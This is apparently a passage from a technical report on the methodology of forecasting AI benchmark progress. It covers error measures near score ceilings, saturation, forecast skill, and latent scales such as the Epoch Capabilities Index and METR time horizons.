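To separate the models' ability from the effect of scaffolding, one can compare the paper's low forecast with results from a similarly simple agent. Pimpale and colleagues' agent has two command shells and a file editor, and it stops after 50 messages or two million tokens. SWE-bench's developers test many models with mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler agent that has only a command line. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Opus 4.5 came first in their February 2026 results, with 76.8 percent.

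| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 54% | 76.8% | −1.04 |
| Best agent | 87% | 80.9% | +0.46 |
| Gap between the two | 1.74 logits | 0.25 logits | +1.49 |

The low forecast was 23 points too low, while the high forecast was too high. Models in a simple agent did far better than the method predicted, and a better agent added far less. These two errors partly cancelled out in the high forecast (−1.04 + 1.49 = 0.45, or 0.46 before rounding), so its apparent accuracy was partly luck. The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too low because they did not allow for recent gains from letting models reason for longer. This would explain the low forecast's error, and the cancellation hid the same problem in the high forecast.

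The split between models and agents is only approximate. A limit of 50 messages can stop a model that would otherwise have solved the task, so some of the 23 points may come from the difference between the two simple agents. An elaborate agent might also have scored higher with Opus 4.5 than Anthropic's 80.9 percent. Epoch AI describes the prompts in Anthropic's tests as similar to those for mini-SWE-agent, and if the rest of the set-up was also simple, the actual gap between simple and best agents was larger than 0.25 logits.

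Later scores confirm that the low forecast was much too cautious. It predicted a score of 90 percent in January 2028, which was at least 16 months too late. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed three models above 96 percent in mini-SWE-agent, led by Opus 5 at 97.0.

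## Open LLM Leaderboard: how saturation hides forecast failures

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified looked accurate partly because two opposite errors cancelled out. Near a ceiling, a forecast can look accurate even without cancelling errors, because scores have little room left to rise and this limits how far off the forecast can be.

Suppose a method always predicts half the true progress. If two benchmarks each gain one logit in a year, one starting from 50 percent and the other from 95 percent, the method predicts a gain of half a logit for both.

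| | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 62.2% | 96.9% |
| Outcome | 73.1% | 98.1% |
| Error of the method | −10.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Error of the no-change forecast | −23.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Skill in points | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Pooling the two benchmarks gives a mean absolute error of 6.0 points, which is not close to the error on either one. If the pool had nine benchmarks starting from 95 percent for every one starting from 50 percent, the pooled error would fall to 2.2 points. The skill figures show that this drop would not reflect better forecasting, because on both benchmarks the method removes little more than half of the error of a no-change forecast.

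Skill in points is less revealing when forecasts are too high. Here are two other methods on the same benchmarks:

| Forecast | Error from 50% | Skill | Error from 95% | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the true progress | +15.0 | 0.35 | +1.2 | 0.62 |
| Always 100 percent | +26.9 | −0.16 | +1.9 | 0.39 |

A method that forecasts twice the true progress has a skill of exactly 0 when error is measured in logits, because it misses by one logit, as does the no-change forecast. When error is measured in percentage points and the starting score is 95 percent, the same method scores slightly better than one that forecasts half the true progress. Even always forecasting 100 percent has positive skill by that measure.

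### A boundary for thousands of models

A large backtest on the Open LLM Leaderboard shows these problems in practice. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score a developer can expect from a given amount of training compute. Most models on the leaderboard are base models trained further, for example to follow instructions, and models built on the same base can score very differently. The researchers therefore fit a boundary that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed.

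They avoid the highest score because it can depend on a single odd model. One version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83 percent on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best version scored 36. The highest score also tends to rise when people submit more models, even if the models are no better. Forecasts of record scores have the same problem.

The boundary q is a sigmoid in the logarithm of the base model's training compute, with an adjustable floor and ceiling. To fit it, Zhang and colleagues minimise a slightly smoothed version of the pinball loss. For a model with score y, the plain version is

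- 0.98 · (y − q) if the model is above the boundary
- 0.02 · (q − y) if it is on or below the boundary

A model that scores one point above the boundary adds as much to the loss as a model that scores 49 points below it. The curve with the lowest average loss is the 98th percentile, for the same reason that the median minimises the average absolute error.

The size of a pinball loss is hard to interpret. An average loss of 0.005 could come entirely from models scoring 25 points below a perfectly placed boundary (0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005), even though weak models are not a forecast error. The loss also shrinks when scores crowd together, as they do near a ceiling.

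The other measure is the coverage error, the share of models at or below the boundary minus the intended 0.98. A negative value means too many models beat the boundary. Zhang and colleagues calculate it separately for several ranges of compute, because a boundary that is too low for large models and too high for small ones could otherwise look correct overall.

### The backtest and its results

Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, from before July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. The table shows the held-out results, averaged over six benchmarks and three tests.

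| Boundary | Pinball loss | Calibration error (average size of the coverage error) |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 0.00623 | 3.60% |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | 0.00500 | 2.81% |
| Flexible rising curve | 0.00492 | 2.41% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00493 | 2.21% |

Replacing the no-change error in the skill formula with the constant's loss gives the sigmoid a skill of 0.21. Training compute therefore helps predict the boundary. The evidence for the sigmoid shape is much weaker, because a set of flat steps does almost as well on pinball loss. Zhang and colleagues reasonably prefer the sigmoid because it is simple and has the lowest calibration error.

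The calibration error can be misleading because coverage, like the benchmark scores, cannot exceed 100 percent, so the coverage error cannot exceed +2 percent. A useless boundary fixed at a score of 100 percent would have an error of exactly 2.0 percent in every range of compute, slightly better than the sigmoid's 2.2. The pinball loss is normally high for such a boundary. If the average model scores 40 percent, the loss is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's. But if the average model scores 90 percent, the loss is only 0.002. On a nearly solved benchmark, a boundary that contains no information can therefore do very well on both measures.

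A coverage error of −2 percent means that 4 percent of models score above the boundary, twice the intended 2 percent. Among 100 models, this could easily happen by chance.

### Four stable benchmarks and one that kept moving

The coverage error stayed within 2 percent from period to period on four benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA (science), MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU). On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, too many new models beat the old boundary, most clearly in the earliest test. The same problem appeared on IFEval to a lesser extent.

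The fitted boundary depends on compute but not on time, so carrying it forward is a kind of no-change forecast, in which a given amount of compute yields the same top scores next quarter as this quarter. That was about right for four benchmarks and wrong for MATH Level 5, and the averages in the table combine the two results. Zhang and colleagues did not test a forecast that extends the boundary's past movement, so we don't know how much of the progress in mathematics was predictable.

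They tested the old boundaries on 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026. The boundaries generally stayed above the best new scores. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where models with a lot of training compute had improved most.

Zhang and colleagues also avoided extrapolating by testing each boundary only at levels of compute that occurred in both periods, which excluded any new model that used more compute than all the earlier ones. Epoch AI's backtest instead held out the models with the most scaled compute. The leaderboard results therefore support a claim about the next model within the range of compute already tested, but they provide little evidence about the next record, which may well come from a model that uses more compute.

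For a training budget of 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundaries were 42 percent on GPQA, 54 percent on MuSR, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 70 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. All four had room to rise, so the 100 percent limit does not fully explain the benchmarks' stability.

### Telling a plateau from a saturated test

Top scores can stay flat because models have stopped improving, or because models are still improving but the test has no room left to show it. A forecast of no change matches the scores in both cases, but in the second case it is wrong about the models.

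Zhang and colleagues examine saturation by asking whether small models have caught up with large ones. They count the models with more than 13 billion parameters that score below the best smaller model released so far. By this count, MATH Level 5 is more saturated than MMLU-Pro. They then fit the logit of the boundary to model size and release date, letting the effect of size change in the later period. The last row of the table gives this later effect in points, starting from the later period's boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model.

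| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary for 13 billion parameters, earliest date | 3% | 15% |
| Boundary for 13 billion parameters, latest date | 94% | 52% |
| Late effect of one unit of log size, in logits | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| The same effect in points | 3.1 | 11.4 |

They conclude that small models have nearly reached the top on MATH Level 5, while larger models keep their advantage on MMLU-Pro. That is true in percentage points, but in logits, model size has a larger effect on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. The percentage-point gap on MATH Level 5 seems to be small because scores there are close to the ceiling, not because larger models have lost their advantage, although estimates in that range depend on rather few failures.

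Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for MATH Level 5 is 54 percent at 10²⁴ operations. A gain of one logit would raise it by 22 points from there, but by less than 4 points from 94 percent. MATH Level 5 failed the stability test most clearly, but it could pass a later backtest because its boundary is closer to 100 percent, even if progress has not slowed.

Zhang and colleagues found that all the benchmarks in the first version of the leaderboard had saturated by the third of four periods, and that MMLU was the only one where extra compute still clearly raised the boundary. They suspect that the tests were too old or that models had seen the questions. When scores are saturated, an old boundary looks stable and a constant does about as well as a sigmoid. They also point out that Sara Hooker used the first version to argue that larger models no longer reliably do better, a conclusion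 that can change with the choice of benchmarks.

Comparing two benchmarks can help show whether one is saturated. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Amin interpreted this as a sign that SWE-bench was nearing saturation, since the models still clearly differed. But the data end in March 2026, a month before Claude Mythos Preview's record, and the close scores turned out to be a temporary plateau.

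The type of task is another clue. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) compares top scores on benchmarks where the leading models are close together. Those scores are near 100 percent on mathematics tests with exact answers, but well below it on most writing tests and some question-answering tests with ambiguous questions. Majumdar attributes the lower scores to prompts that do not contain enough information to determine the expected answer, so no model can score 100 percent. This is plausible, but the theory does not give a numerical ceiling for a particular benchmark, and top models can also be close together because they share a weakness that a later model will overcome.

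### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues, whose definition of saturation this text uses, turned the closeness of the top models into a number. With s₁ and s₅ as the best and fifth-best scores on n tasks, their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R is the gap between the two models' scores divided by the gap's estimated noise. If the five best models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or more, and very high when it is 0.9 or more.

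Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 and 14 of those reached 0.9. The share was higher among benchmarks more than five years old (55 percent) than among those less than two years old (43 percent), but the difference could be chance. Larger tests had lower values, partly because the formula depends on noise, which falls as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks with secret test questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 had them, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

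The index does not measure nearness to the ceiling, the other half of the definition, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. For SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, with a best score of 80.9 percent and a fifth-best of 79.6, the index is 0.99. A forecaster who had dropped the benchmark because of that value would have missed its 13-point jump.

Using √n instead of n also makes it easier for a benchmark to count as highly saturated. For 500 tasks, it multiplies the estimated noise by 4.7. With scores around 80 percent, a benchmark on which five models are spread over 7 points still counts as highly saturated, although that gap is 2.8 times the ordinary standard error. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five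 categories. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

In a backtest, the index could mark test points that carry little information. One would compute it from the scores known at the cut-off date, since later scores would be leakage, and flag a point only if the index is high and the best score is also close to the ceiling. The second condition needs a measure of the remaining room. With a ceiling of 100 percent, dividing the distance to the ceiling by the standard error of the score gives

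room in standard errors = √( n(1 − p) / p )

which is roughly the square root of the number of unsolved tasks when p is near 1. At 95 percent, a benchmark of 500 tasks has room for an error of about five standard errors, and one of 43 tasks has room for only 1.5. The second benchmark could hardly show that a forecast was too low, whatever the models did.

### Averaging skill over many series

Since skill adjusts for the remaining room, one might average it over all the benchmarks in a backtest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, faced a similar task with 682 records of AI training runs. A forecaster sees the first fifth of a run and predicts the rest. Some runs record a loss and others a reward, so errors in their original units cannot go into one average. For each run, they divide the method's mean absolute error by that of a forecast that repeats the last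 value, and then take the geometric mean of these ratios:

skill = 1 − exp( mean of ln(error ratio) )

They average within groups of similar runs first and then across the groups, so that a large group does not dominate the overall average. A benchmark backtest could treat each benchmark as a group.

In the first of their example's two runs, the method's error is 0.05 and the last value's is 0.20, a ratio of 0.25. In the second, the errors are 0.30 and 0.20, a ratio of 1.5. The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.61, so the skill is 0.39. Adding up the errors before dividing gives a ratio of 0.35/0.40, so the skill is 0.125. With the geometric mean, halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out.

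When benchmarks are at different levels, the geometric mean keeps those in the middle of the scale from dominating the result. In the half-progress example, it gives a skill of 0.57, while summing the errors gives 0.54. Almost 90 percent of the summed no-change error comes from the benchmark that started at 50 percent.

The geometric mean has a weakness too, because one lucky forecast can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose a method's error is 1.5 times the no-change error on nine benchmarks and 0.01 times the no-change error on the tenth. Its average skill is +0.09, although it was less accurate than the no-change forecast on nine of the ten benchmarks. If its error on the tenth is exactly zero, the logarithm of the error ratio is minus infinity and the average skill is 1, the maximum. Exact hits are quite likely on saturated benchmarks, where the same few scores keep recurring.

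A series that does not change causes a different problem, because its error ratio would require dividing by zero. In 17 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs, the recorded value never changed after the first fifth of the run. Zhao and colleagues excluded these runs for every method rather than replace the zero with a small constant. This seems right, because the choice of constant would determine the ratio. A two-point error would give a ratio of 20 with a constant of 0.1 and 200 with a constant of 0.01.

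But leaving out the flat series also removes the cases where a no-change forecast is perfect, so a method that predicts progress on a stalled benchmark is not penalized. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of mistake when they forecast the best score so far of AI research agents, which, like benchmark records, rises in steps with long flat stretches between them. The language models predicted gains that did not occur, and on single runs no forecaster did better than repeating the last value. A backtest that leaves out flat series should at least report how many there were and the method's error on them in points.

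Relative errors were also unreliable in this study when the values were close to zero. Zhao and colleagues ranked 26 forecasting methods by several measures. The rankings usually agreed, but for one group of fine-tuning runs, the ranking by relative error in the final value had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ranking by absolute error. Several of those runs ended with a loss near zero. Failure rates on nearly solved benchmarks are also close to zero, so their relative errors would be unreliable too.

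### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to report errors separately for low, middle and high scores at the cut-off, as suggested for the phases of an S-curve. In the half-progress example, this replaces the single figure of 6.0 points with 10.9 and 1.2. However, each band has fewer cases. Six benchmarks with three test periods each give 18 results, or about six per band, so one unusual benchmark can determine a band's average. Separate figures are still worth having when performance differs sharply between groups. In the study of training runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a skill of 0.65 on fine-tuning runs and −0.15 on reinforcement-learning runs. Averaging the two would have made it look like a moderately useful forecaster.

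Reporting skill alongside the error in points requires no bands and puts all the benchmarks on one scale. But skill fails on flat series, and near the ceiling it penalizes overly high forecasts too little. Also reporting skill in logits solves the second problem, provided that neither the forecast nor the outcome is exactly 100 percent.

Logit errors would expose the half-progress method because its forecasts are half a logit too low everywhere. These errors should be reported with their sampling noise, which is much larger near the ceiling. If both benchmarks have 500 tasks, the miss is about five standard errors for the outcome of 73.1 percent but only 1.5 for the outcome of 98.1 percent. The first benchmark is good evidence against the method, but it would take about 11 benchmarks like the second to estimate the method's error equally well. Using logit errors this way also requires knowing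 the number of tasks and having some idea of the true ceiling.

The last option is to drop saturated points. This keeps easy cases from making the average error look too low, but the result depends heavily on which points are dropped and when. Suppose four benchmarks stand at 80 percent and a method predicts that each will gain one logit, reaching 91.6 percent. Two stall at 83 percent and the other two reach 97 percent.

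| Benchmarks in the backtest | Mean error of the method | Mean error of no change | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.0 points | 10.0 points | 0.30 |
| Only the two that stalled | 8.6 points | 3.0 points | −1.86 |
| Only the two that saturated | 5.4 points | 17.0 points | 0.68 |

An analyst who removes every benchmark that ended above 95 percent is left with the second row, and would wrongly conclude that the method is far worse than forecasting no change. Excluding saturated benchmarks always favors forecasts of slow progress, because it removes the cases where progress was fast. Selecting benchmarks by their scores at the cut-off avoids this, and would keep all four benchmarks here, since they all stood at 80 percent.

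This selection can also happen without the analyst intending it. Developers stop reporting scores on tests their models have nearly solved, and leaderboards close, as the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard did in March 2025. Akhtar and colleagues could include only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, so their sample may lack some that developers abandoned after solving them. A forecaster who collects only benchmarks with complete histories has partly selected by outcome, even if the other selection criteria are strict.

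A good compromise is to keep every data point in the main results, report them by band with skill beside the error in percentage points, and then repeat the calculation without the saturated data points. The rule for excluding those should use only the scores at the cut-off, for example by leaving out benchmarks with fewer than ten unsolved tasks. If the two calculations favor different methods, the choice of method depends on nearly solved benchmarks.

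### When a small error is enough

However, a small error near the ceiling may not matter to someone who wants to use a model for tasks like those in the benchmark. The difference between solving 96.9 and 98.1 percent of them is 12 tasks in a thousand, compared with 109 in a thousand for the benchmark that started at 50 percent. A large logit error or low forecast skill doesn't change the practical result for this user. Akhtar and colleagues make the related point that saturation is good news when a test is valid, since it means models have mastered the task.

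The reply is weaker when the user cares mainly about failures. The method predicted 31 failures per thousand and 19 occurred, so its forecast was about 60 percent too high. The method's accuracy on the score is also not very impressive, because a user who assumed the score would stay at 95 percent would have been wrong by only 3.1 points.

The reply also doesn't help someone choosing a forecasting method for a new benchmark. New benchmarks usually start with low scores, because their makers want room for progress. If the half-progress method has a published average error of 2.2 points, measured mostly on tests with scores near 95 percent, its user will expect a similar error on a test where models now score 50 percent. But if progress continues at one logit a year, the forecast will miss by 10.9 points.

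## The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR time horizons: forecasting on an unbounded scale

A forecaster can try to avoid the cap by forecasting a model's underlying capability, which has no upper limit, instead of its score on any one test. Statisticians call such a quantity latent because they have to infer it from results instead of observing it directly. Elo ratings and principal components are also latent, but forecasters used them only as a step in predicting scores. With the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, they forecast the latent quantity itself.

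### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the ECI. It predicts the score of an AI model on a benchmark as

score = σ( α(C − D) )

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets the model solve many more of them.

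The fit estimates every C, D and α together from a table of published scores. Most of the table can be empty because models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks. If one model has taken both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty. The fit can then compare weak models that took only the easy test with strong models that took only the hard one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores. Epoch AI now uses 59 benchmarks and reports the index for 264 models.

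The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

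### From capability error to score error

Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(score) = α(C − D). If a forecaster has the right slope and difficulty but the wrong capability, the difficulty cancels out when one subtracts the outcome from the forecast:

logit error = α × capability error

The capability error is therefore the logit error divided by the slope. Epoch AI's documentation compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) with a slope of 0.21. A forecast that misses by half a logit is off by about 6 ECI points on WeirdML and 2.4 on ARC-AGI.

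As an invented example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.15, and the forecaster predicts that the best model will have a capability of 156. Its capability turns out to be 160.

| Difficulty | Forecast score | Actual score | Error in points | Logit error | Capability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 35.4% | 50% | −14.6 | −0.60 | −4 |
| 140.4 | 91.2% | 95% | −3.8 | −0.60 | −4 |

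The same error in judging the model's capability produces a forecast error almost four times as large, in percentage points, on the first benchmark. One percentage point corresponds to about 0.27 ECI points at a score of 50 percent and 1.4 at 95 percent.

### Forecasts and a backtest

Ho and colleagues plotted the capability of each record-setting model against its release date and fitted a straight line. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the line by three years gives about 4.4 units in October 2028.

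To make that number meaningful, they converted it into a METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Across models with both measures, the conversion has an R-squared of 0.85:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The forecast for 2028 is a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 11 weeks at 4.4 units and 17 at 4.5, but only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the two figures are 48 and 70. An increase of 0.1 units, about two months of progress, raises the predicted horizon by 45 percent.

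Ho and colleagues backtested their method from a single cut-off, the start of September 2024, which they chose as the hardest date for it. They extended the trend in record capabilities from that date and compared it with the following year. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just after the cut-off. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimated pace to 0.42 units a year and increases the error.

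They report the result as a graph rather than an average error, but their other estimates suggest its size. When they fitted a trend with one change in slope, capabilities rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. A forecaster who assumed the earlier pace for a year while models improved at the later one would miss by 0.34 units and have a skill of 0.51 against a no-change forecast. A strict backtest would also refit all the capabilities and difficulties using only scores published by the cut-off, because, according to Epoch AI, new results can shift the values even of models whose own scores have not changed.

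### A forecast lowered for saturation

In her January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra used the index to predict benchmark scores. The highest ECI was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 for the end of 2026. She estimated that this corresponded to about 85 percent on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, but lowered her forecast to about 80 percent because she thought progress would probably slow near saturation. For benchmarks far from saturation, she used the score the index implied.

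The reduction is 0.35 logits. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, had scored 25 to 27 percent on these tiers. Together with 85 percent at an ECI of 169, that suggests a slope of about 0.15 logits per ECI point. Her adjustment therefore corresponds to 2.4 ECI points, or two months of progress.

Saturation alone probably doesn't justify lowering the forecast from 85 to 80 percent, because the sigmoid already flattens near 100 percent and the figure of 85 includes that slowdown. A further reduction needs another reason, such as a group of unusually hard problems or a ceiling below 100 percent. A ceiling of 94 percent, for example, would lower 85 to 80. Epoch AI later put the error rate of the original Tiers 1–3 at 43 percent. If models fail every faulty problem, the highest possible score on that version was 57 percent, and neither of her figures was attainable. The forecast could be tested fairly only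 on the corrected version, which did not yet exist.

### What a nearly solved benchmark adds

The benchmark scores behind the index still saturate, but each benchmark becomes less informative about capability gradually as scores rise. At a score of p, the score rises at a rate of α·p(1 − p) per unit of capability. The information a score provides about capability is the square of that rate divided by the variance of the noise.

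The original fit used least squares, which gives a one-point deviation the same weight at every score. Epoch AI's current version assumes noise proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it gives more weight to deviations at high scores. The table uses a slope of 0.15, and its last two columns are approximate.

| Score | Gain per ECI point | Information under least squares | Information in the current version |
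|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 points | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 points | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.7 points | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.15 points | 0.002 | 0.04 |

A perfect score shows only that a model's capability is far above the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI clips all scores to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, a score of 99.9 percent would by itself put a model 46 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, but that number depends mostly on the clipping limit. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent.

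Old benchmarks still help place older models on the scale, but measuring the latest models requires new, harder ones. Most scores on these new benchmarks are near zero, and Ho and colleagues think this probably makes the fit overestimate how hard the benchmarks are. A forecast that converts the index into a score on a very new benchmark may therefore be too low.

### How a wrong ceiling biases the index

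Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.15, a difficulty of 140 and a true ceiling of 90 percent, but the analyst assumes a ceiling of 100. A model with a capability of 140 scores 45 percent instead of 50, so the analyst infers a capability of 138.7, which is 1.3 points too low. A model with a capability of 160 scores 85.7 percent instead of 95.3, so the analyst infers 152.0, which is 8.0 points too low. As a result, 20 points of progress look like 13.3. In the joint fit, results from other benchmarks would correct part of this error, and this benchmark's fitted slope and difficulty would absorb some of the rest.

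Assuming too low a ceiling has the opposite effect. To correct for faulty problems, Epoch AI divides scores on the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by 0.57, so a score of 50 percent becomes 88 percent. If models can pass some of the faulty problems and the real ceiling is 70 percent, the corrected score should be 71 percent. With a slope of 0.15, the difference inflates the model's estimated capability by 7 points. Models do sometimes pass problems that auditors have judged faulty, as happened on SWE-bench Verified.

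### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty differently. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then records whether a model succeeds. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per model on each task, followed by a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = σ( β(ln h − ln t) )

Here t is the human time and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. If β is 1 and the horizon is 4 hours, the model should complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

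*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that this is the same kind of model as the ECI, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulties from human working times instead of inferring them from AI scores.

The natural error measure is therefore ln(forecast horizon / actual horizon). Multiplying it by β gives the logit error in the predicted success rate on a task of any length. The log ratio also suits horizons because they have grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecast of half the actual horizon is one doubling too low, a log ratio of −0.69, whether the actual horizon is two hours or twenty. The error in hours would be ten times larger at twenty hours.

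### The cap returns

A time horizon has no maximum, but the longest tasks in a suite limit how long a horizon it can measure reliably. The fit can locate the 50 percent point only if the model succeeds on some tasks and fails on enough longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. Because there were so few long tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* eventually warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

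The problem had appeared before models reached that limit. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the tasks gave little basis for an upper bound. The top of the interval is about 13 times the bottom, a gap of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. This measurement therefore could not show that a forecast of 6 hours or 60 hours was wrong.

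Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says these errors probably push the 50 percent horizons of the best models upwards. One correction would cut those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out a cut anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. A 30 percent cut shifts a forecast's log ratio by 0.36, or half a doubling, even though the forecast and the model stay the same.

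The time horizon is also close to being a transformed version of a bounded score. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* finds that the share of METR's tasks a model solves rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. If that rate continued, a model that solved 82 percent of the tasks would reach 100 percent after only three more doublings. A model that solved every task would have no finite horizon, just as a score of 100 percent has no finite logit.

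Cotra allowed for the limit when she forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours well. For her 80th percentile, she wrote that the horizon would be too long for METR to bound accurately, but that the actual figure would probably be around 40 hours.

METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about one work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

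These figures are second-hand. If they are right and a work week is 40 hours, the outcome is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, and her median is too low by a log ratio of 0.51, which is less than three months of progress at that pace. The longer tasks have raised the cap, but their lengths are partly estimates. If the estimates for long tasks are all 50 percent too high, a horizon in that range will also be about 50 percent too high.

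Some of the new tasks have a floor problem instead. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If every model fails a task, the result shows that they are all below some level of ability, but not how far below.

### Do the units mean anything?

The main objection to a latent scale is that its units come from the modelling assumptions. Under the ECI's logistic curve, the step from 27 to 88 percent on a benchmark is three times as large as the step from 27 to 50. A different curve would give a different ratio. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the fit also depends on every benchmark having the same curve, only shifted or stretched. If the curves can differ in shape, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

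As a check, Ho and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent. The two fitted about equally well, with typical errors of about 10 points. Under the straight line, a forecast four ECI points too low misses by the same number of percentage points whether the score is 95 percent or 50 percent. The data therefore do not show whether logits or percentage points better reflect a misjudgement of capability.

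A change in the mix of benchmarks may also explain part of the miss in the September 2024 backtest. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, at about the time reasoning models did, so the index may have tilted towards what those models do best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures but not on an index built from WeirdML alone. It suggests that WeirdML's limit of five attempts may hold reasoning models back, so the result does not settle whether the change in tests contributed to the miss.

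Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95 percent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore does not depend on a few benchmarks, but random subsets cannot correct a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Adding dimensions makes the results less stable. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into four dimensions. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, in which the dates when AI matches various groups of people shifted by months to years.

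Epoch AI accepts that absolute ECI values mean nothing by themselves and says it may revisit the two anchor models, which creates a practical problem for anyone forecasting the index. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official values if Epoch AI changes its method, and the person who settles the question can adjust them if their meaning changes. Changing only the scale's zero or unit does not affect skill, because the method's error and the no-change error change by the same factor, but a refit that moves some models relative to others can.

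### Scoring the forecast on observed results

The best reply to the objection is to convert the forecast back into benchmark scores, which can be observed. The forecaster predicts a capability, uses the slopes and difficulties known at the time to turn it into scores on named benchmarks, and waits for the results. The units then don't matter, because stretching part of the capability scale and changing the benchmark curves to match leaves every predicted score the same. Whoever judges the forecast must keep the original slopes and difficulties, since refitting them with the new scores would leak information from the results into the forecast.

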